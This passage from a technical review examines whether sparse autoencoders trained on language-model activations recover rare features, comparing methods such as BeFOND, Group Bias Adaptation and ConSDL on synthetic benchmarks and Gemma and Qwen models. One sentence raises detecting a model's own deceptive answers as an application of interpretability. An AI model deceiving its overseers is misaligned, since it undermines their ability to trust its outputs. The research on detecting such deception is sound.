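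For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt naming it and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a human judged whether the concept was the most important part of any of the explanations. They estimated the concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the autoencoders' training data.

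Common concepts almost always had their own latent, and rare ones seldom did. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary were live, so its threshold was slightly below 1 in 12 million. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the three dictionaries' curves of the chance of having a latent against frequency nearly coincided. They concluded that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live latents to have a feature for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

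A power law with α close to 1 would explain this threshold. If a dictionary learns roughly the m most common atoms, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to m^(−α), or 1/m at α = 1. The number of live latents grew about 11-fold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, so the threshold should fall by a factor of about 11 at α = 1 and about 18 at α = 1.2. The data probably cannot distinguish these two values of α, but they fit a prefix whose length is proportional to m much better than one of length m^(1−1/α), which at α = 1 does not grow with m.

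The counts measure something weaker than recovery of an atom, because a latent passed if its explanation matched the concept, even if it didn't fire on most mentions of that concept. The autoencoders' training data also closely resembled the model's own, so a missing latent could mean that the model had never formed the feature. One example suggests that the dictionary missed at least some features the model had formed. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Other latents may still represent a missing concept in combination. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" together identify New York City.

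### Width scaling and feature manifolds

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models how training distributes latents among features, which helps show when a prefix proportional to m is plausible. The model assumes that features occupy orthogonal subspaces and that each latent is used for only one feature. If feature i receives n_i latents, it contributes p_i L_i(n_i) to the loss. The best dictionary minimises the sum of these contributions, subject to the n_i adding up to m.

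For an ordinary atom with a fixed coefficient, the first latent removes nearly all the loss and further latents remove none. The best allocation is therefore one latent for each of the m most common atoms. This recovers far more atoms than the recovery principle guarantees, because the model assumes an exact optimum and no merged atoms. The remaining loss is proportional to the tail mass, so for α above 1 it falls as m^(−(α−1)). So a power law in the frequencies produces a power law in the loss, which training runs also show.

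At α = 1, the explained variance grows logarithmically with the number of atoms recovered. In the million-atom example, the 131,072 most common atoms leave 14% of the variance unexplained, and doubling their number lowers that share by about five percentage points.

A *feature manifold*, meaning a feature that varies continuously like the circle described earlier, can have a loss that falls slowly, as L(n) = n^(−β). If all features have this loss, equalising the benefit of one more latent across features gives

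n_i ∝ i^(−α/(1+β)).

The number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to m when α is below 1 + β. Above that threshold, most new latents go to common features, and the number grows only as m^((1+β)/α). With β = 0.05, multiplying the number of latents by ten multiplies the number of features with at least one latent by 5 when α = 1.5 and by 7.5 when α = 1.2.

A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation with α = 1.5, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were ordinary atoms. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the manifold. For β = 0.05, one more latent on the manifold lowers the loss by about 2 × 10^(−10) relative to the manifold's frequency, which is about the relative frequency of the atom at rank 3 million. Assigning a latent to any rarer atom would therefore lower the loss less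 than adding it to the manifold.

Whether this happens in language models depends on both exponents. In two Gemma Scope autoencoders, latent frequencies fall with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 between ranks 100 and 10,000. The paper treats 0.57 and 0.74 as α − 1, but the slope of frequency against rank gives α itself. An α of 0.57 to 0.74 is below 1 + β for any positive β, so manifolds would not absorb most of the latents. The published fits for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b are steeper, and splitting or merging could distort all of these slopes. With α near 1, the risk seems limited, but it would be greater if frequencies fell more steeply among rare features.

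The value of β depends on the shape of the manifold. For hollow spheres of dimension 6 to 8, experiments gave a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. This case is probably more realistic, because features in real models vary in strength. The levelling off is the strongest reason to doubt that manifolds take many latents away from rare features.

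Gemma Scope dictionaries also show little sign of crowding. If thousands of latents covered a low-dimensional manifold, many would have a very close neighbour. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents have a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, and in the one the paper examined more closely, those neighbours were dead. This test is better at ruling out crowded circles than crowded spheres, because ten thousand latents placed at random on a sphere in eight dimensions have nearest neighbours with a cosine of only about 0.94.

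*The Geometric Wall* (2026) later found that the geometry of the activations predicts, layer by layer, how quickly reconstruction improves as dictionaries grow. In its experiments on 150 synthetic manifolds, intrinsic dimension determined the rate of improvement, and curvature determined the error that remained at the largest width. Attributing slow improvement with width to a long tail of rare atoms therefore requires first ruling out curved manifolds.

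## Training so that rare atoms are learned

An autoencoder can miss rare atoms even when it has a latent for every atom and enough samples, because training ends before it has fitted them. Ordinary gradient descent, like the 2015 algorithm of Arora and colleagues, learns each atom at a speed proportional to its frequency.

### Why gradient descent is slow on rare atoms

Take one atom a that is active with probability p and coefficient ±1, and suppose the encoder already estimates that coefficient correctly. If the decoder vector is currently â, a sample with the atom has a squared error of ‖a − â‖², and a sample without it has none. Half the average squared error is therefore (p/2)‖a − â‖², and a gradient step with learning rate η changes â by

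η p (a − â).

Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηp, so the time needed to halve the error is proportional to 1/p.

With M atoms and independent random signs, each decoder vector follows this rule with its own p_i. Under a power law, the rarest atom takes p₁/p_M = M^α times as long to learn as the most common one, or a million times as long in the million-atom example. If the coefficients are correlated, the speeds depend on the eigenvalues of the matrix of average products x_i x_j. Its diagonal entries are the p_i, so its largest eigenvalue is at least p₁ and its smallest is at most p_M. The slowest time is therefore at least M^α times the fastest.

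Raising the learning rate does not solve this, because training on atom 1 becomes unstable once ηp₁ exceeds 2. At η = 1/p₁, the rarest atom's error shrinks by one part in a million per step, so a tenfold reduction takes 2.3 million steps. With 4,096 tokens per step, that is 9.4 billion tokens, about seven times as many as plain averaging needs for an error of 10%. Smaller batches allow more steps for the same number of tokens, but each step is noisier. The calculation is optimistic, since a real encoder also has to learn when the atom is active, and it gets few examples of that.

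Most autoencoder training uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the root mean square of its recent gradients. Near the solution, these gradients are mostly noise, and their mean square is proportional to p/B for a batch of B samples. Dividing p by √(p/B) leaves a speed proportional to √p, so the ratio between the fastest and slowest atoms' speeds shrinks from M^α to M^(α/2), or from a million to a thousand in the example. Vafaii and colleagues prove that the local condition number, the ratio between the fastest and slowest speeds near the solution, is at least M^(α/2). They assume known coefficients and hold Adam's divisor at its expected value. Holding the divisor fixed is a rough approximation for very rare atoms, because Adam at its usual setting averages over about the last 1,000 steps, and with 1,024 tokens per batch the rarest atom appears only about once in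 1,400 steps.

### Equal learning speeds in BeFOND

BeFOND, the method that Vafaii and colleagues propose, changes both how the autoencoder estimates activations and how it updates the dictionary. Each latent is either on or off, and the method estimates the probability that each is on for every sample without using an encoder. It starts from probabilities learned across the data, then revises them repeatedly. A latent becomes more likely if its decoder vector matches the sample, and less likely if other latents already account for the match, which is called explaining away. For example, a wet lawn suggests rain or a sprinkler, but if the roof is wet too, rain explains both and the sprinkler becomes less likely.

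The dictionary update divides the gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a parameter affects the probabilities the model assigns to data. A rare atom's decoder vector affects few samples, so its Fisher information is small. In the one-atom case, the Fisher information equals the atom's frequency p, so dividing by it turns the step ηp(a − â) into η(a − â), which doesn't depend on p.

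For a whole dictionary Â, let Â* be the dictionary that fits the current batch best given the estimated activations, and let E be the matrix of average products of those activations. The two methods then change Â at these rates:

gradient descent: −η(Â − Â*)E,

Fisher-corrected descent: −η(Â − Â*).

The correction resembles one from older work on dictionary learning. If every estimated activation is certain, Â* is the MOD update from the convergence theorem of Ruetz and Schnass, and BeFOND moves part of the way towards it.

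The theorem assumes that the estimated activations stay fixed while the dictionary changes, but in real training they change after every update. It also requires the average products under the model's prior probabilities to equal E, both for single latents and for pairs. If they match only to within a factor of 1 ± ε, an extension still guarantees a speed of at least (1 − ε)η. The theorem does not explain how a latent first comes to respond to a particular atom.

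Equal speeds within a batch also do not help the latents learn atoms that are absent from that batch. With 2,048 samples per batch, the rarest atom of the million-atom example appears in about one batch in 700. In the other batches, Â* contains no information about this atom, but by the theorem's formula the atom's decoder vector still moves towards Â* at full speed. The latent could therefore lose what it has learned before the atom appears again, unless the learning rate is very low.

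### Scores on the rarest quarter of features

Vafaii and colleagues ran their main synthetic test on data from the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, with 16,384 latents for 16,384 atoms and about 200 million training samples. They matched latents to atoms one to one and averaged the F1 scores of the rarest quarter of atoms. The table also shows how well the learned directions match the true ones (1 is a perfect match) and how many latents never fired on a million test samples. Results with several runs are averages over three seeds.

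| Method | F1, rarest quarter | Direction score, all atoms | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.187 | 0.483 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.298 | 0.536 | 1,672 |
| Matryoshka | 0.405 | 0.583 | 5,159 |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 0.524 | 0.651 | 149 |
| Mean-field inference with Adam | 0.726 | 0.784 | 570 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.824 | 0.813 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.952 | 0.898 | 0.3 |
| BatchTopK, modified (one run) | 0.585 | 0.812 | 504 |
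| JumpReLU, modified (one run) | 0.729 | 0.861 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, modified (one run) | 0.846 | 0.841 | 495 |

BeFOND clearly recovers rare atoms best on these data, but the learning rule is only part of the reason. Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It reaches 0.824 without the Fisher correction, which suggests that better estimates of the activations account for much of the improvement. The standard autoencoders also do much better when modified with remedies for dead latents, a decaying learning rate and different sparsity levels.

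An ablation gives more direct evidence for the learning rule. With the Fisher correction applied to both the activations and the dictionary updates, BeFOND reached an F1 of 0.280 on the rarest quarter after 1,000 updates. A version that corrected only the activations and updated the dictionary by ordinary gradient descent scored lower even after 100,000 updates. Vafaii and colleagues tuned the versions separately, so other settings also differ, but those settings alone are unlikely to explain why the second version scored lower after a hundred times as many updates.

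Each of the benchmark's rarest atoms appears about once in a typical batch of 2,048 samples, which is about 700 times as often as the rarest atom in the million-atom example. The test therefore shows that BeFOND helps when rare atoms appear regularly but are learned slowly. It does not cover atoms that are missing from hundreds of consecutive batches.

### BeFOND on Gemma-2-2B

Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 50 million tokens. The results at 524,288 latents were as follows.

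| Test | BeFOND | Best standard autoencoder, 50 million tokens | Gemma Scope, 8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of detecting a concept with one latent | 0.789 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| RAVEL, selective intervention | 0.827 | 0.748 | 0.756 |

The first test averages 113 classification tasks. RAVEL tests whether changing latents alters one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without altering its others. Neither test directly measures the recovery of rare features. BeFOND's scores keep rising as the dictionary grows, whereas those of the standard autoencoders mostly level off. The extra latents could be learning rarer features or cleaner versions of common ones, and neither test distinguishes the two. With five latents instead of one, BeFOND's advantage in accuracy is only about 0.3 percentage points.

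The token comparison leaves out the 500 million tokens that Vafaii and colleagues used before training to work out how to rescale the activations. The rescaling made the activations vary equally in all directions. Their own standard autoencoders received the same rescaled data, so the comparison with those is fair, but the comparison with Gemma Scope involves different preparation.

BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same number of tokens. At 524,288 latents, the first million tokens took 989 seconds on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 70 for BatchTopK. At that speed, 8 billion tokens would take about three months instead of a week. The extra time matters because the rarest atoms need large training sets. Vafaii and colleagues mention related work by Picozzi that corrects the decoder updates of a TopK autoencoder but keeps its encoder. That approach might be a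 faster compromise.

### Latents tuned to an atom's frequency

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control how often each latent fires instead of how fast it learns. They generated data with three active atoms per sample, all equally common, and adjusted the latents' biases so that all of them fired at a chosen frequency q. They then measured what share of the atoms the latents recovered. Recovery was high only when q lay in a band around the atoms' own frequency p, which they call *neuron resonance*. The band was wide when d was larger than √M and narrow when it was smaller. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their theory puts it at

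p ≤ q ≤ min(√p, d p).

A rough calculation shows why firing too often is harmful. A latent's update is approximately an average of the samples on which it fires. If it fires on a share q of all samples and the atom is active on a share p, at most p/q of the samples in that average contain the atom, and the rest only add interference.

Chen and colleagues' dividing line between a narrow and a wide band is d = √M. They expect a narrow band for real models because M is much larger than d, but √M is only 1,000 for a million atoms, and Llama-3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. If the formula also holds when frequencies are unequal, a latent could find the direction of the rarest atom in the million-atom example while firing up to 1,200 times as often as the atom, so it would recover the direction well before the activations.

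Since nobody knows the atoms' frequencies in advance, their algorithm, Group Bias Adaptation, covers a range of them:

1. Divide the latents into groups, ten by default, and give each group a target frequency. The targets fall by a constant factor from one group to the next, for example from 10% to 0.01%.
2. Train the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, without a sparsity penalty and without changing the latents' biases.
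3. For each latent, keep track of how often it fires and of its largest input to the activation function.
4. After a fixed number of samples, lower the bias of every latent that fired more often than its target. Raise the bias of every latent that fired almost never.
5. Keep all biases between −1 and 0, reset the counts, and return to step 2.

The target is effectively an upper limit on how often a latent fires. If a latent fires less often than its target, its bias stays the same unless it almost never fires. A latent in the 10% group can therefore still learn an atom that appears in 1% of samples.

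In one synthetic test, the algorithm recovered few atoms when the range of its targets did not include the atoms' frequency. Half of the samples had 3 active atoms and half had 20, so each atom was active in about 9% of samples. With targets from 0.1% to 50%, the algorithm recovered all 128 atoms at a cosine of at least 0.9. With targets from 0.1% to 1%, it recovered only 3.9% of them. TopK autoencoders recovered 98.4% of the atoms when they kept 20 latents per sample, but only 24.2% when they kept 30.

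### What the recovery theorem covers

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the algorithm recovers every atom in a constant number of steps when the atoms are random Gaussian vectors and the coefficients are positive. This version has a single group of latents with a fixed bias, and the latents learn independently of one another. To their knowledge, this is the first guarantee for the training of a sparse autoencoder rather than for the minimum of its loss.

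The short version of the theorem in the main text assumes that all atoms are equally common. The full version in the appendix relaxes this only slightly, to

p_i ≥ p₁/polylog(M) for every i,

where polylog(M) is some fixed power of log M. Under a power law, p₁/p_M is M^α, which eventually exceeds any power of log M. The theorem therefore does not cover heavy-tailed frequencies. Adding more groups doesn't change this, because the condition concerns the data. Chen and colleagues note that their analysis applies to each group separately, but each group then needs the same balance condition.

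Another condition limits how often atoms occur together. When one atom is active, the chance that any other given atom is also active must be much smaller than 1/√M, which is 0.001 for a million atoms. If atoms fire independently, the 695 most common atoms in the million-atom example violate this condition. Nested features, such as the earlier Python library atom, also violate it.

The theorem also needs a very wide autoencoder, with at least about

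m ≥ M (1/q)^S

latents. The proof relies on every atom having some latent that is already unusually well aligned with it before training starts, and finding such a latent by chance takes many attempts. In the million-atom example, the theorem allows q to be at most about 0.0005, which gives m ≥ 10³⁹. Chen and colleagues confirm in small experiments that the required width grows exponentially with S, though they do not measure it at anything like this scale.

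For unequal frequencies, the evidence is therefore experimental. Chen and colleagues made half of 384 atoms rarer than the other half and compared four groups of latents with a single group. Four groups recovered clearly more atoms when the rare atoms were less than 0.3 times as common as the others. This supports using several groups, but two frequency levels are a much easier case than a power law over a million atoms.

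### Group Bias Adaptation on language models

Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders with 66,000 latents on Qwen2.5-1.5B activations from about 100 million tokens. Group Bias Adaptation reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK at the same sparsity and was slightly more reproducible. Across pairs of runs with different seeds, only 0.37% of its latents (about 240) had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 0.32% (about 210) for TopK. Nearly all of these matched latents were among the 10% with the highest maximum activation, so the result is little evidence about the rest of the dictionary. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more reproducible than either method by most of the criteria.

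On Gemma-2-2B, the method ranked first on four of nine measures in a comparison with six other designs at similar sparsity. It explained 90.2% of the variance, against 87.1% for the next best, and 97% of its latents were alive. It also had the lowest absorption score, 0.004 against 0.016. Absorption occurs when more specific latents take over some of a general latent's cases, as happened to the latent for words beginning with "a" in the earlier example. A low score is encouraging for nested features, but it does not show that the rare ones are present.

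Chen and colleagues report that setting the algorithm's target frequency below 0.01% sharply increases the share of latents that are dead, to more than half in some settings. Counting firings over too few tokens probably contributes. On Qwen, the algorithm adjusts biases after 40,000 tokens. In the million-atom example, 97% of atoms appear less than once in 40,000 tokens on average. A latent that fires on only one of these atoms would usually have a count of zero, so the algorithm would raise its bias until it fired on something else. Counting over tens of millions of tokens would avoid this but make the adjustments much slower.

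### Dead latents and their remedies

A latent that never fires receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it usually stays dead. Each dead latent leaves one fewer for the atoms not yet learned, most of which are rare. In the synthetic test above, the standard JumpReLU autoencoder lost half its latents this way.

Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by *resampling*, or periodically restarting dead latents in new directions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) uses a simple version that picks one random sample for each dead latent and points the latent in the direction of the part of the sample that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. This favours atoms the dictionary lacks, but it still finds the more common of them first. If a dictionary has learned the 131,072 most common atoms of the million-atom example, a missing atom chosen from a random sample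 has only about a 1 in 2 million chance of being the rarest one.

The usual remedy now is the extra training signal that Gao and colleagues introduced, an auxiliary loss. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) gives its general form. If e is the reconstruction error left by the live latents, and ê is the best attempt of a selected group of dead latents to reconstruct that error, training also reduces

‖e − ê‖².

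In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, this loss term has a weight of 1/32 and uses up to 256 dead latents at a time. At most 3 of 16,384 latents were dead at any recorded checkpoint. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports that the loss reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216 in an autoencoder for text embeddings. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), 61% to 83% of a standard autoencoder's latents were dead in three layers of Qwen3-8B without the loss, and almost none were dead with it.

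*Size Doesn't Matter* describes this loss or an equivalent as part of every major public recipe its authors know of, although Gemma Scope has no separate loss for dead latents and relies on its initialisation and a gradual start to training. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) points out that even with the loss, a latent whose input is always negative gets no gradient if the auxiliary path uses an ordinary ReLU. It solves this by letting a small part of the negative values through, in the auxiliary path only.

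Reviving latents does not guarantee that they learn rare atoms. The auxiliary loss averages over samples, so each atom still contributes in proportion to its frequency. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that even with this loss, some latents in very sparse autoencoders fired only occasionally, and they interpret this as a sign that training had settled in a poor solution. In the table above, the autoencoder with an L1 penalty has far fewer dead latents than the modified Matryoshka autoencoder but a much lower F1 on the rarest quarter.

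Remedies tuned on synthetic data can also damage latents that have learned very rare atoms. The modified Matryoshka autoencoder restarts any latent that has been inactive for 100 updates, or about 100,000 samples. A latent that fired only when the rarest atom of the million-atom example was present would have a 93% chance of being silent for that long. MinFire reserves a place for each latent's strongest positive activation in every batch of 1,024 samples, so a latent for a very rare atom would often fire when that atom is absent. The 10-million-token window that Gao and colleagues used is much safer for a million atoms, since the rarest one appears about seven times in that many tokens.

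### Making rare features common in the data

Changing the training data avoids many of these problems. As in the earlier Python example, an atom that is r times as frequent in the selected text reaches any given number of firings in 1/r as many tokens. For a selection from a larger corpus,

r = (share of the atom's appearances that the selection keeps)/(share of the corpus that it keeps).

A search that keeps 1% of the text and 60% of an atom's appearances therefore gives r = 60. This reduces the number of tokens the autoencoder has to train on. The original corpus must still be large enough, because the selected text cannot contain more of the atom's appearances than the corpus does.

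Enrichment also speeds up learning and helps a small dictionary cover rare atoms. Making an atom ten times as frequent makes plain gradient descent learn it ten times as fast and, by the earlier estimate, Adam about three times as fast. In the million-atom example, the same increase would make the rarest atom as frequent as the atom at rank 100,000 is in the original data. The rarest atom would then be worth including in a dictionary of 131,072 latents, provided that the selection doesn't make too many other atoms more common.

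Atom frequencies measured on enriched data differ from the atoms' ordinary frequencies. To get the ordinary frequencies, an analyst has to divide by r or run the trained autoencoder on unselected text.

### Specialised autoencoders

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) turn this idea into a procedure in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They start with a small set of seed texts about a subject, search the language model's training data for similar texts, and continue training an existing autoencoder on the texts they find.

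For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of papers as seeds and selected 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, a general web collection. They then adapted an autoencoder with 16,384 latents for the model Gemma-2b. They compared several ways of searching:

- BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with the seeds.
- Dense retrieval compares embeddings, so it can find related texts that use different words.
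- TracIn looks for texts whose gradients point in the same direction as those of the seeds, which would make training on them reduce the error on the seeds.

Muhamed and colleagues judged the results by how well the language model predicted physics text from the reconstructed activations. Dense retrieval was better than BM25, especially on physics questions written in a different style from the seed papers. Applying TracIn to the results of a first search helped slightly more. Continuing to train on unselected web text gave the worst results. Training repeatedly on only the seed papers improved performance on similar papers but worsened it on the questions, so the variety added by the search matters.

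They also checked whether rare physics words had latents. For each latent, they listed the ten tokens whose prediction it promotes most, then counted how many tokens of each frequency appeared on at least one list. The specialised autoencoder covered noticeably more of the rare tokens. This is their most relevant result for rare features, but it is indirect, because a latent can promote a word without firing on the samples where the corresponding atom is active.

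The clearest numbers come from a classifier that had learned to use gender as a shortcut for telling professors from nurses in short biographies, because all professors in its training data were men and all nurses were women. Muhamed and colleagues removed latents that carried gender information and tested the classifier on balanced data. The specialised autoencoders had trained on 8 million tokens selected with only five biographies as seeds.

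| Latents removed from | Accuracy, all groups | Accuracy, worst group | Worst group after retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General autoencoders | 88.5% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised autoencoders | 90.2% | 88.5% | 89.5% |

The gain of 12.5 percentage points in the worst group is large, but it nearly disappears when the classifier is retrained after the removal. Gender is also common in ordinary text. The experiment shows that specialised autoencoders separate a subject's features more cleanly, which is useful, but it provides little evidence about features that are rare within that subject.

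### Giving more weight to badly reconstructed samples

Within the selected text, some atoms are still much rarer than others. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a *tilted loss*, which replaces the average of the samples' losses L₁, …, L_n with

(1/t) log((1/n) Σ exp(t L_i)).

The tilted loss is close to the ordinary average when t is near zero, and close to the largest loss in the batch when t is very large. Suppose 999 samples have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 1. The ordinary average gives that sample 0.1% of the weight in the gradient, but the tilted loss with t = 10 gives it 89%.

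In a small test on a model trained on children's stories, the tilted loss reduced the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens, but slightly raised the average error. On physics text, it increased the coverage of rare tokens further. A language model given written explanations of the latents also predicted their activations more accurately.

This does not necessarily bring the latents closer to individual atoms. Muhamed and colleagues found that many latents became broader and fired more often, which they describe as trading some precision for better recall. The loss also does not distinguish a missing rare atom from other sources of error. If ten equally strong atoms are active and the dictionary lacks one, the missing atom accounts for only a tenth of the sample's squared length. A sample with a noisy or unusual activation can easily have a larger error, and so get more weight.

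### Later work on specialised dictionaries

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies domain-specific training to medical text, because a limited dictionary trained on broad data mostly learns common patterns. Its medical autoencoders learned features that were more specific and easier to interpret than the medical features in Gemma Scope. The paper also concludes that an autoencoder of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires, because little variance remains unexplained. That conclusion is too strong for rare features, because tens of thousands of rare atoms can together account for less than 1% of the variance, as the million-atom example showed.

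*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) extends an existing autoencoder to a new domain. Boosting generally means training an additional model on the existing one's errors. In principle, this suits rare features because the new latents don't have to relearn what the old dictionary already covers. But the errors can still contain poorly fitted common atoms, so the new latents may refine those instead of finding new ones.

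These methods can enrich the data only for features that someone can already search for. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that unrepresentative seed texts can lead the autoencoder to miss relevant concepts. A search also finds texts that resemble the seeds on the surface, which may not be the texts where the atom fires. For example, Muhamed and colleagues suggest detecting deception as one application, but texts about deception may not activate the same features as a model's own deceptive answers. A feature that nobody has thought of has no seeds, so its frequency in a general corpus still determines how many tokens the autoencoder needs to learn it.

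## Testing whether rare features were recovered

Changes to the data or the training method are worth making only if rare atoms end up in the dictionary. Synthetic data provide the strongest test, because the analyst knows every atom. For a real model, the analyst can make two weaker checks: whether separate training runs learn the same latents, and whether latents match labelled concepts of known frequency.

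### Averages that hide the rarest quarter

Suppose a dictionary has a perfect latent for each of the 750,000 most common atoms in the million-atom example and none for the other 250,000. Together, the missing atoms account for about 0.695 × ln(4/3) ≈ 0.2 of the ten firings per token. If the atoms are nearly orthogonal and equally strong, this dictionary gets the following scores.

| Score | Value |
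|---|---|
| Explained variance | 98% |
| F1, averaged over the latents | 1.00 |
| F1, averaged over all atoms | 0.75 |
| F1, averaged over the rarest quarter of atoms | 0 |

The average over latents is perfect because a missing atom has no latent that could lower it. But about 18% of tokens contain at least one missing atom, and each missing atom accounts for about a tenth of the token's squared length, so the loss isn't negligible for those tokens.

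Good reconstruction can hide much worse failures, as in Plascencia's runs, where typically fewer than 4% of the atoms had a matching latent.

### SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 atoms, of which 34 are active per sample on average. The atoms' base frequencies range from 0.4 down to 0.0005, a ratio of 800. They fall more steeply than a pure power law with the benchmark's exponent of 0.5, which would give a ratio of only 128.

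The atoms also depend on one another, as features in text do. Two-thirds of them form trees in which a child can fire only when its parent does, and two children of the same parent never fire together. Weaker random correlations connect the rest.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five autoencoder designs with 4,096 latents each on 200 million samples. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct each sample separately, had the best average F1, about 0.88. Logistic regression trained with the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common atoms. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect those atoms linearly, but the autoencoders do not use all of it.

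Matching pursuit explained the most variance but scored poorly on both directions and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which made the atoms overlap more, matching pursuit explained even more variance but matched the atoms less well. Vafaii and colleagues gave it one latent per atom on the same benchmark and found it was one of the better methods, so the ranking of methods may depend on dictionary size.

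The benchmark's standard scores are a poor measure of how well rare atoms are recovered. To compute the average F1, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find the closest atom to each latent, score that pair and average over the latents. With 4,096 latents, the average leaves out at least 12,288 atoms. They recommend a narrow dictionary with good reason, since real autoencoders probably have fewer latents than the model has features. But a test of rare atoms has to average over atoms, as Vafaii and colleagues did for the rarest quarter.

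### ConSDL and its frequency sweep

Choi and colleagues vary the tail exponent and the number of atoms separately, which makes it possible to distinguish the effects of unequal frequencies from those of a large dictionary. They also propose a method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), that replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for every sample. Each training step goes as follows:

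1. For each sample y, find the non-negative activations f that minimise ½‖y − W_d f − b_d‖² + λ‖f‖₁, using an iterative solver.
2. Keep the latents that are active in this solution and refit their values without the penalty, which had made them too small.
3. Hold the activations fixed and update the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. An extra penalty pushes apart latents that fire together and point in similar directions.

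This alternation resembles the algorithms that Ruetz and Schnass analysed, but it searches for the support more carefully than thresholding does. The search is slow, and ConSDL takes about ten times as long per token as TopK for a dictionary of 12,288 latents on the small language model Pythia-160M.

The synthetic test covers 16 settings, combining four dictionary sizes with four exponents. The atoms are random directions in 768 dimensions and fire independently, and every method gets as many latents as there are atoms. Choi and colleagues trained each method for five passes over a million samples, with three random seeds. The table shows the mean cosine between atoms and their matched latents, which would be about 0.15 for two unrelated dictionaries.

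| Method | Atoms | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 3,072 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| ConSDL | 6,144 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| ConSDL | 9,216 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| ConSDL | 12,288 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
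| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

ConSDL is clearly the best of the three in every difficult setting. Its activations are accurate too, with an average correlation of at least 0.90 with the true coefficients in all 16 settings.

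Rare atoms only partly explain the standard autoencoders' failures. With 12,288 atoms, TopK fails even when all of them are equally common. Unequal frequencies double its score from 0.18 to 0.36, probably because some atoms are then common enough for it to learn. At α = 1, the ReLU autoencoder reconstructs the samples worse than a constant guess would. Its training seems to have failed altogether, so its low score is weak evidence about its ability to recover rare atoms.

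A shortage of samples does not explain these failures either. In the hardest setting, the rarest atom appears in about 490 of the million samples. By the earlier calculation, someone who knew which samples contained it could average them to get an estimate whose cosine similarity with the atom is about 0.96.

ConSDL's average cosine of 0.92 in that setting could mean that every atom scored 0.92, or that 91% of the atoms were recovered perfectly and the rest, about 1,150, no better than chance. Choi and colleagues do not break the scores down by frequency, but they report that 154 of ConSDL's latents were dead, so at least that many atoms had no working latent of their own. ConSDL also activated 117 latents per sample when only about 50 atoms were present, so more than half of those activations must be false. Most of the false ones are probably weak, since the coefficients still correlate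 well.

### Testing atoms that fire once in a million tokens

The rarest atom in Choi and colleagues' hardest setting is about as common as the rarest in SynthSAEBench. Its frequency is

60/(12,288 × 9.99) = 4.9 × 10^(−4),

where 9.99 is the sum of 1/i over all 12,288 ranks. Neither study therefore tests whether a method can learn atoms that fire once in a million tokens.

Such a test would take little compute. SynthSAEBench accepts any set of frequencies, and for 16,384 atoms it generates 300,000 samples per second on one GPU. An atom with a frequency of one in a million would fire about 900 times in 900 million samples, which would take 50 minutes to generate. At the training speed that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report, a standard autoencoder with 4,096 latents would take about an hour and a half to train on them. A test with a million atoms is also possible, but generation slows to 7,000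 samples per second, so generating 900 million samples would take about two days.

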